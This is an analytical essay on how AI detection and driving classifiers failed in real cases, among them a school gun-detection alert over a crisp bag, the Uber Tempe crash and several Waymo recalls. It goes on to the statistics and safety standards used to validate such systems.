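The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and had not detected the crisp bag as a threat. Allen was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, at a slight angle, with the end sticking out slightly beyond his fingers.

Omnilert had given a different explanation in October. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, company spokesman Blake Mitchell blamed the peculiar lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Mitchell said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen said it looked like a bag of chips when the police showed it to him. Hindustan Times' *AI flagged Doritos bag as gun, police handcuff four Maryland teens* (2026) reports that he also told a television station he had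 been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026) summarises their complaint, which alleges that the software flagged the bag with a 90% confidence rating and that the three officials who cancelled the alert recognised it as crisps. No court has ruled on these claims.

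The inspector general and Omnilert agree that the way Allen held the bag mattered but disagree about whether the bag's appearance did. Omnilert could help settle this by running the same software on the stored image with the bag edited out, and again with the bag in place and the hand in another position. None of these accounts mentions such a test, so both explanations remain interpretations of a single output.

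There is also no evidence that the input was unfamiliar. The software may have had few training images of crumpled foil in evening light. Or it may have had thousands of images of hands holding guns at that angle, in which case it confused two things that look alike, as vision-language models did when they mistook ketchup for blood. Outsiders would need the training data to tell which explanation is right.

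The inspector general found no bias in the system, reasoning that the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that receives no information about race can have different error rates for different racial groups, for example if skin tone affects the contrast between a hand and the object in it. Investigators would need to compare false-alarm rates between groups of students to find out whether this system does, and a single incident does not provide enough data for that comparison.

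### Counting Omnilert's alerts

Baltimore County staff have received thousands of alerts since the school system bought the software in 2023. According to the Banner, the inspector general reported that fewer than 1% of them required alerting law enforcement.

Coverage of the lawsuit turned this into a different claim. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, the inspector general found that 99% of alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* gives the figure as more than 99% and describes these alerts as false positives that did not require a police response.

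Suppose the software sends 5,000 alerts and staff need to call the police about 40 of them, or 0.8%. Another 300 alerts correctly show the holstered pistols of police officers who work at the schools, so at most 94% of the alerts are false, even though 99.2% required no call. The 40 calls might also turn out to be about umbrellas and phones, which would make those alerts false too. Most of the actual alerts were very probably false, but the inspector general's figure does not give the share that were.

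It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because calculating one requires the number of harmless scenes the software examined. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, claims in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over 9,500 cameras, that would be about one false alarm per camera every two years. Even at such a low rate, nearly every alert could be false, because guns in schools are so rare. This also means the complaint's 90% rating cannot be the probability that Allen held a gun, unless alerts with that rating were far more reliable than the rest.

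Omnilert and the school system at first defended the alert as a success. In CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, the company says the system "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it for review, and the superintendent at the time made the same argument. After the lawsuit, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that what happened to the students should not have happened. It defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, saying that missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and added that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

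A low threshold makes sense when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but how bad a false alarm is depends on what people do with it. If reviewers stop nearly all false alarms, each one takes a minute of someone's time. If some send armed officers to a group of teenagers, the average false alarm does much more harm, and the threshold should rise or the review should become more reliable.

### Entrance scanners in Baltimore City

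Baltimore City's school system is separate from the county's and uses a different kind of detector. Students at 27 high schools walk through scanners made by Evolv. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports figures that school officials gave a city committee. The scanners process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% of them, or some 4,200 a day, trigger an alert. Harmless things such as laptops, cans and drink containers cause nearly all of these alerts.

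The scanners had found one BB gun in the current school year and no weapons in the previous one. If the alert rate was the same that year, staff handled about 750,000 alerts over 180 school days without finding a weapon. These false alarms have little to do with unfamiliar inputs, since a laptop is one of the most common objects in a school bag.

The schools' chief of staff, Allison Perkins-Cohen, suggested that the scanners act as a deterrent, which could explain why they found no weapons. Students may also have brought none before the scanners arrived, or may have carried some through undetected. Staged tests with inert weapons could at least check the last possibility.

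The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv's scanners missed weapons in schools on several occasions while flagging harmless belongings. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes the November 2024 settlement, which barred Evolv from making "unsupported claims" about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. The FTC's case was about advertising and did not establish how often the scanners miss weapons.

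The FTC highlighted a 2022 case in Utica, New York, in which a student carried a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners in his backpack and, according to police, later attacked a classmate with it. Public accounts don't establish whether the sensor received too weak a signal from the knife or the software classified a clear signal as harmless. A hunting knife is not a new kind of weapon, but experts told Undark that smaller weapons and knives remain difficult for such systems to detect. Evolv's scanners have also detected weapons, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack in January 2025.

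### A gun outside the cameras' view

In January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school and sent no alert.

Mitchell told Undark that cameras were present, but that the student did not brandish the gun in view of any camera running gun detection. If so, the classifier never received an image of the gun, so a more accurate one would have made no difference. The failure lay in where the cameras were placed or which ones were connected. Omnilert says it now recommends turning on detection for all eligible cameras where feasible.

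This is the company's account, but news reports also said that the gun was not visible from the camera locations. Landes reports in *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student* that a student has sued Omnilert over the shooting. Footage from every camera on the gunman's route, with a list of the cameras that were running detection, would show whether the gun was visible to any of them.

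A gun that no camera captures is still a miss for someone who relies on the system. If Omnilert tested its classifier only on images of visible guns, the miss rate would exclude cases like Nashville.

### The changing labels before the Tempe crash

Investigators rarely publish a classifier's successive outputs before an accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the companies it investigates, did so for a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives this sequence:

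| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
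| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software labeled unknown objects "other". The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The changes of label did more harm than any single wrong label. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history and could no longer use her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road.

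At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the car began a one-second delay that Uber had programmed into its emergency response to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at about 63 km/h.

Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car from about 71 km/h within 28 metres, which it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. Full braking 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled her a bicycle, would therefore have prevented the collision. Immediate full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 25 km/h.

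The NTSB found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not trace the changing labels to a gap in the training data, so its findings do not establish an out-of-distribution failure, even though a person pushing a bicycle at night is less common than a person walking alone. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

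Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software and told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The replay is a useful check that the company fixed this failure, but it is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians, because the revision was prompted by this same case.

### A utility pole with a low damage score

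Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. When it finds a safety defect, it must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the fix is only a software update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) reproduces Waymo's account of a crash on 21 May 2024, in which a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. The car had no passengers and nobody was hurt. NHTSA (2024) described the defect as a possible failure to avoid "a pole or similar object". The recall covered 672 vehicles, and Waymo had updated them all by 6 June.

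*Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (The Drive, 2024) reports that the update raised the poles' damage score, which rates how much harm a collision with an object would do. Planning software can use such a score to decide which objects the vehicle must always avoid and which it may touch, such as a plastic bag or an overhanging twig. If a pole's score is close to a twig's, the planner may let the vehicle hit the pole to complete a manoeuvre.

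The software therefore probably recognised the pole and then classed it as passable. An unfamiliarity detector would have helped little, since poles are among the 19 Cityscapes classes and line most city streets. The software gave a familiar object the wrong score, which, in the terms used earlier, resembles an error in the cost of a miss more than an error in the probability p.

The map also seems to have contributed to the crash. Waymo listed both its driving software and its map as affected components and updated both. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a critical commentary, suggests the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It crashed when it had to pull over and the map led it to treat the area containing the pole as safe. The commentary also questions how a low damage score for utility poles could get through peer review, simulation and road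 testing. One possible answer is that testers had checked poles and pulling over, but not a pole inside a permitted pullover area.

*Waymo Llc* (2024), a copy of NHTSA's entry, describes another 2024 recall, of 444 cars whose software could inaccurately predict how a towed vehicle would move. A towed vehicle is a familiar class in an unusual arrangement, and a detector can label it correctly while the planner predicts that it will drive like any other vehicle.

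### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the resulting recall, which concerns cars that may slow down but not stop after they detect a flooded lane.

This also looks like a hazard that the software detected but treated as passable. The word "detect" leaves some doubt, though, because software can recognise water without recognising that it is too deep. Cameras and lidar sensors receive light from the surface, so a shallow film of rain can look much like half a metre of water. If Waymo's software detected the flood but underestimated its depth, the classifier missed the property that made the flood dangerous. Deep floods are also rare in ordinary driving, so the training data may have contained few of them, but the recall documents do not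 identify this as the cause.

Waymo first responded by keeping the cars away from floods. According to NHTSA (2026), an interim update tightened weather-related limits on where the cars could operate and changed their maps while Waymo developed a permanent remedy. All affected cars had received the update by 20 April. These restrictions reduce how many floods the cars encounter but do not improve how the software responds to them, so a later fall in incidents would not show that the classifier had improved.

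### Closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones on three days. The Washington Times (2026) reports one such incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in the Phoenix area, where the cars drove past signs announcing ramp closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure.

Waymo filed a recall in June covering all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation system. It said the cars might fail to recognise the construction zone "and/or" give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the software may have recognised the closed lane and chosen it as the lesser danger. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes the part of the recall notice that describes the Phoenix cars as having failed to recognise the closures, so those six entries fit the first cause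 better.

Neither the version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo submitted on 17 June nor the 2 July revision identifies a gap in the training data as the reason the software missed some construction zones. Unfamiliar layouts could be the reason, since cones, signs and temporary lanes vary a great deal between zones, but this is a guess.

The remedy began on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). It was meant to make the cars detect when they are in a closed zone and avoid entering one. But problems continued, and California barred Waymo from its freeways in November after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide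 and filed a new recall on 19 November for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. It said this happened in unusual circumstances and had caused no reported collisions or injuries, and it was still working on a remedy.

The June update may have worked only on closures like those from the spring, or the later entries may have had another cause. To find out which, someone could run the June software on recordings of the November closures and check whether it recognised them.

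A second recall filed that day followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Because the car had already recognised a person directing traffic, the failure was closer to losing track of a hidden person than to misclassifying a visible one. Waymo had completed the update for this defect on 6 November.

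In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let its cars proceed too early after stopping for a school bus. The company said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this had caused no collisions and that the sensors for avoiding people remained fully functional. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the reported violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update. That pattern is worrying, but a larger fleet or closer monitoring could also produce more reports.

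### The cases sorted by cause

| Case | Where the failure arose | Evidence that the input was unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville shooting, 2025 | Not sensed, according to Omnilert | None; the classifier received no image of the gun |
| Utica knife, 2022 | Not sensed or not recognised | None |
| Tempe crash, 2018 | Sensed but not recognised as a pedestrian; delayed braking and an inattentive operator | Possible, not established |
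| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Not recognised | Possible, not established |
| Bay Area lane closure, May 2026 | Not recognised, or given too little priority | Possible, not established |
| Freeway entries before the November 2026 recall | Unclear | Possible, not established |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Detected but judged passable; depth perhaps not recognised | Possible, not established |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Probably recognised but judged passable | None; poles are common |
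| School buses, 2025 | Recognised, then passed too early | None |
| Kenwood alert, 2025 | False alarm, correctly cancelled, then mishandled by people | Not established |

None of these cases involved people ignoring a correct alert. Kenwood comes closest, because people there failed to use the correct information, but that information came from the reviewers, not the software.

The table also cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Waymo files a recall when it identifies a defect it can describe, and lawyers sue when someone has been harmed. If a classifier fails once on a strange object and nothing comes of it, there will probably be no public record. The lack of a failure proven to result from novelty is therefore weak evidence that novelty is unimportant.

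### Misses, exposure and ground truth

As at airport checkpoints, nobody can count the weapons that get past a school's detectors unnoticed. ZeroEyes, another camera-based system, has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", according to a company statement to Undark. This total doesn't separate real guns from fake ones, and nobody can calculate a miss rate from it without knowing how many guns the cameras recorded but the software missed.

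The spring recall filings also omit a total: they list 13 entries into freeway construction zones, but not how many closures Waymo's cars encountered. Thirteen entries would be 1% of 1,300 closures but 0.01% of 130,000. Twelve of the entries happened on two days, so the 13 are not independent failures. Every car of the same generation runs the same software, so one confusing closure can mislead each car that passes it.

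The number of recalled vehicles doesn't measure how often the failure occurs. NHTSA (2026) lists 3,871 cars as potentially affected by the construction-zone defect, which is the number that had the software installed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo estimated that 100% of the 1,212 recalled units had the defect, meaning that each ran a copy of the same faulty program.

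Checking a classifier's output also requires establishing what was really there. At Camp Butner, excavation showed what was in the ground. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff and school officials judge the alerts from images, and if they cancel an alert for a real gun, the records will count it as a false alarm. The NTSB had the sensor logs from the Tempe crash, but such investigations are rare and each covers a single crash. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that researchers do not yet know how well they work in real settings.

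Waymo generally responds to safety concerns by comparing crash rates. It says that its technology outperforms statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries. Such a comparison divides the number of crashes by the distance driven, which recall filings leave out, and sets the result against an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions. Injuries are also harder to overlook than a car driving through an empty construction zone. Crash rates are therefore better than a list of incidents for judging whether the cars cause fewer injuries overall, provided that the human benchmark covers similar roads and counts crashes in the same way.

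But a crash rate measures the whole system, including the car's speed and braking and the company's decisions about where and when to operate. A car that avoids freeways and storms can have a good record even if it can't recognise closed lanes or floods. The incidents that led to the November recall, in which cars drove into closed lanes, did not affect the injury rate because nobody was hurt.

Even a serious weakness can have little effect on the average injury rate if the hazard is rare. Suppose that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and an automated car has one. If the car also meets one deep flood per million miles, always drives into it, and injures someone in one out of ten cases, its injury rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 per million miles, still far below the human rate.

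## From test results to a safety claim in another domain

A classifier can have a rare weakness even if the injury rate is low or it missed no hazards in a test. How much such a test proves depends on how many hazards it contained and how the testers chose them.

### No misses in n trials

A classifier with a miss rate of m finds all of n independent hazards with probability (1 − m)^n, the formula used earlier for buried test munitions. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

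(1 − m)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

m ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − m) ≈ −m, which holds when m is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If 300 trials produce no misses, the miss rate is probably below 1%. Supporting a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so supporting the 1% bound then takes about 470 trials.

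Only hazards count as trials here. If one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon, a checkpoint would have to screen about 30 million bags to encounter 300 weapons, and someone would have to identify all 300, including any the classifier missed. Testers therefore usually plant or stage the hazards.

The trials must also be independent. Liang and colleagues used thousands of images of ten blunt weapons. If a classifier either always detects a given weapon or always misses it, those images amount to only ten trials. Ten trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%.

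### The chance that the next object is of a new kind

Planted hazards belong to kinds that the testers know about. To judge the overall risk, they also need to know how often something else will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this kind of problem during their codebreaking work in the Second World War:

P(next object is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁/n

Here n is the number of objects observed so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

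To see why this works, suppose we remove each observation in turn. If no other observation is of the same kind, the removed object would have been new to somebody who had seen only the others. This happens for N₁ of the n observations. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) calls this a crude leave-one-out estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that, for independent draws from one distribution, the expected share of observations whose kind appears only once is very close to the expected probability of drawing an unseen kind.

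In an invented example, crews have identified 2,000 munitions on similar ranges, and 24 types turned up only once. The chance that the next munition is of an unseen type is about 24/2,000, or 1.2%. Overseers then plant 300 munitions of known types, and the classifier finds them all, which supports a miss rate below 1% for those types. If it misses every munition of an unseen type, its overall miss rate could be as high as 0.988 × 1% + 1.2%, or about 2.2%. Adding the 1.2% would be unnecessary if the 300 test munitions were a random sample of those in the ground, because the sample would include new types as often as they occur there.

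The estimate depends on what counts as a type. At Camp Butner, an analyst could have listed projectiles with and without driving bands as one type or two. Finer categories leave more types with only one example, which raises the estimate. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* extends the method to measurements without natural categories. An analyst could then count a munition as unique if no other has polarizabilities within a chosen distance of its own.

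### Rare kinds and new sites

The Good-Turing estimate can be accurate even when there is a long tail of rare kinds. According to *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), its relative error becomes small with enough data if the frequencies roughly follow a power law. But the estimate fails for geometric distributions, in which each kind is a fixed fraction as common as the one before. If that fraction is a half, a sample of 2,000 objects will typically contain at most a few kinds seen only once, and often none, in which case the estimate is zero even though unseen kinds remain. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) likewise concludes that the estimate is reliable only under assumptions about the distribution.

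When the estimate is reliable, a long tail makes it fall slowly. If the second most common kind is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, the probability of an unseen kind shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Reducing it from 1.2% to 0.12% would require crews to identify about 200,000 munitions instead of 2,000. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the same difficulty for cars: if the events that trigger dangerous behaviour have a heavy tail, developers may be unable to afford to discover enough of them, even if they have dealt with every hazard they know about.

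The rule of three remains valid for a random sample, but it bounds the average miss rate over all kinds of hazard. Suppose a classifier always misses ceramic knives and detects everything else, and ceramic knives make up 0.1% of the weapons brought to an airport. A random sample of 300 weapons would include no ceramic knives 74% of the time. The testers would then correctly conclude that the miss rate at the airport is below 1%. At a courthouse where 20% of the weapons are ceramic knives, the same classifier would miss one weapon in five.

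The Good-Turing estimate also applies only to the source that supplied the observations. It might correctly give a 0.1% chance that the next observation at the airport will be of an unseen kind, but that figure would provide no information about the chance at the courthouse.

### Requirements for road vehicles and aircraft

ISO 21448, published in 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, comes closest to requiring an estimate of this kind. Developers look for scenarios that cause dangerous behaviour, correct the problems and then evaluate the remaining risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* quotes the standard as requiring them to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small". A developer could use Good-Turing in that judgement, but would first have to decide when two traffic scenarios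 are of the same kind. The 2021 draft also has a chapter on activities after release, when cars will encounter scenarios that the developers didn't find.

ISO's guidance on machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties that developers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk, but it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. The contents of a 2024 ISO draft include dataset validation, virtual and physical tests, field data, and re-approval after retraining. Applying such general guidance evidently takes more work, because standards bodies began a separate technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, in June 2026.

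UL 4600 (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). A safety case for trucks on a desert motorway therefore doesn't cover the same trucks in a city, even if they use the same classifier.

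In response to the EU's AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA explained in 2026 that developers need evidence, including robustness tests and performance monitoring, that a system performs safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The boundary of this domain matters because a runway camera tested only in clear weather could still receive images of snow. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into evidence about a neural network.

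### Changes to medical devices

Medical regulators face a related problem when manufacturers retrain a classifier that is already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists the plan's parts: the planned changes, a method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing application for each change it covers. Other changes may still require one.

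A manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain a classifier for a new scanner and test it on patients from several hospitals. However, the guidance concerns changes to the device, and a hospital that buys a different scanner changes the classifier's inputs without changing the classifier. The hospital or manufacturer would presumably need some other form of monitoring to notice a loss of sensitivity.

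### Accreditation for munitions classification

The rules for former firing ranges are much more specific. The Department of Defense's founding memo, *Establishing the DAGCAP* (2016), set up an accreditation programme for companies that classify buried metal. According to A2LA, one of the accrediting bodies, accreditation involves a review of the company's quality system and a five-day demonstration at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Renewal every two years includes another demonstration, this time with data from a synthetic site.

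Accredited companies still face blind tests on their projects. Under version 3.0 of the requirements from the Department of Defense (2025), the government or its representatives bury inert test items at locations unknown to the company. If the company fails to detect, classify or recover one of them, and the government didn't cause the failure, the company must immediately stop the affected work across the project. It then has to find the cause, check whether other projects have the same problem and get a plan to correct it approved before work resumes.

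A stoppage doesn't prove that a company performs unusually badly. On a project with 60 test items, a process that misses 1% of munitions has about a 45% chance of missing at least one test item. The investigation is still useful, because the cause may affect many munitions, as a noisy instrument would.

The department does not prescribe one way to classify munitions missing from the official library, but each company must have a procedure for doing so and must agree with its customer on how to treat inconclusive signals. The requirements also call for digging up some objects that the company classified as harmless. Analysts predict each object's size or general shape before the dig, then compare the prediction with the object itself.

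Comparing the software's predictions with what is found makes much better use of a small sample than only looking for missed hazards. Suppose a checkpoint searches 10,000 bags that its classifier cleared and finds no weapons. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% for the share of cleared bags that contain a weapon. But if only 0.001% of all bags contain one, the search would very probably find none even if the classifier missed every weapon. On a range, each piece of scrap from such a dig tests whether the software estimated an object's properties correctly, even if no munition turns up. A checkpoint could similarly compare the software's descriptions of harmless bags with their contents.

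The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Advanced Geophysical Classification Validation of Software Capability* (2025) sets a separate test for software and requires developers to revalidate their software after any change. Changes to functions such as target selection, the physical model or the classification method require a full test. To pass with a ranked list, the software must detect and correctly classify every munition, and its false alarms must number no more than 40% of the harmless objects in the test area.

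This test is weaker evidence than a blind trial because the developer could tune the software to the test site. The developer may use a public dataset, and it scores its own list before the workgroup reviews the result. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of munitions. If the test area contains 30, finding them all only supports the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%.

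The documents have reached different stages:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The 2022 edition is current. ISO lists a second edition at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026, and ISO intends it to replace the first. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The 2024 edition is current. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, but lists two revision projects as abandoned. |
| UL 4600 | The third edition, from 2023, was still the most recent on sale in June 2026. |
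| EASA specifications | EASA published the proposal in November 2025 for three months of consultation and planned a second one for 2026, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | The FDA issued the current final version in August 2025. |
| Munitions requirements | Version 3.0 has the date August 2025. The department cleared it for publication on 13 March 2026. |

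The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the date of the aviation proposal, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports the plan for a second proposal.

### What each method assumes

A method that works on a firing range may depend on conditions that a checkpoint or a car cannot provide. The most important ones are:

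| Method | True labels | Similarity between test and use | Safe default and time to defer | People who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Testers create the situation and know the answer | Needed for a failure rate, but not to prove that a failure is possible | Not needed | A pass doesn't cover tricks the testers didn't try |
| Uncertainty estimate with abstention | Labelled data for calibration | Needed for correct probabilities | Both needed | Fails if someone makes a hazard look familiar |
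| Conformal bound | Labelled hazards for calibration | Exchangeability, or correct weights for a known change | Both needed if uncertain cases go to a person | The guarantee no longer holds |
| Blind trial | Needed for all objects, including those the classifier passed | Later sites must resemble the trial site | Not needed | Covers only the hazards in the trial |
| Hidden test items | Known for the planted items | Items must resemble real hazards | Not needed | Fails if people switch to other items |
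| Incident monitoring | Somebody must discover the misses | Future use must resemble past use | Not needed, but harm may come first | The record becomes outdated |

Hidden test items are the easiest of these to use where nobody can discover natural misses, because the testers know what they planted. Threat image projection already uses this idea at checkpoints, although inserting an image tests less of the system than sending a real object through the scanner. With either version, testers also need ordinary bags to measure the false-alarm rate.

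Exchangeability is harder to check. An operator can compare the classifier's features at the old and new sites, and a large difference is a good reason to recalibrate. But similar features don't prove that the sites are alike. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, dogs had almost the same features as cats, so this comparison would have shown little difference between a site full of cats and a site full of dogs.

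When a classifier abstains, a person needs time to decide, and a clearance crew has that time but a car often doesn't. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second, so its designers can't rely on a person to decide about an object 50 metres ahead. They can make the car slow down when the classifier is uncertain, but they have to test how often it slows unnecessarily and whether other traffic can react.

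An adaptive opponent invalidates a guarantee that averages over hazards. If a conformal threshold misses 5% of the weapons in a representative sample, a smuggler who learns which weapons belong to that 5% can bring only those, and the miss rate for that smuggler is 100%. Such opponents also limit what a checkpoint operator can borrow from road-vehicle standards, because the new ISO 21448 draft excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

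### Carrying over a procedure

The Department of Defense modelled the munitions programme on a procedure from another field, laboratory accreditation. The programme's requirements supplement ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The programme kept internal audits, investigation of errors and independent review, but not every laboratory practice. For example, laboratories trace their measurements to the international system of units, which the department considers neither possible nor relevant for classifying buried metal, so it uses a library of munitions and numbered reference objects instead.

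ISO is making a similar transfer with *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a committee draft that will establish principles for machines with various levels of automation. Developers could keep the method of searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, but a list of motorway scenarios would be of little use for an excavator working beside people on foot.

Each domain needs its own measurements, even if the procedure stays the same. A munitions classifier can pass the software test while flagging 40% of harmless objects, because the crew still avoids 60% of the unnecessary digs. Baltimore City's school scanners, which alert on about 30% of entries, would meet the same limit but stop thousands of people every morning.

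Experiments that tried one method on several kinds of data also suggest that a result on one kind may not hold on another. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped on distorted photographs but not on altered advertising records. Miller and colleagues found an accuracy pattern in satellite images that did not hold for tumour images. Both studies compared datasets, and neither took a complete validation procedure, from planting hazards to acting on alerts, and applied it in a different safety field.

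A school that wanted to adopt the blind test items used on firing ranges could keep these steps:

1. The operator fixes the software version and alert threshold before the test.
2. Independent testers choose inert weapons and send them through the entrances with adult volunteers at times unknown to the screening staff.
3. The testers count every weapon that gets through as a miss, whether the sensor, the software or a person failed.
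4. After a miss, the operator finds the cause, corrects it and repeats the test with different weapons.

With 100 independent attempts and no misses, the school could claim a miss rate below about 3% for weapons like those in the test. It would still have to measure false alarms on its own students' bags and choose a threshold that suits its staff and the burden of a search. It would also have to warn the police, so that nobody draws a gun on a volunteer. The test would still be blind for the screening staff, but because the police would know about it, it would not show how officers respond to an alert they believe is real.
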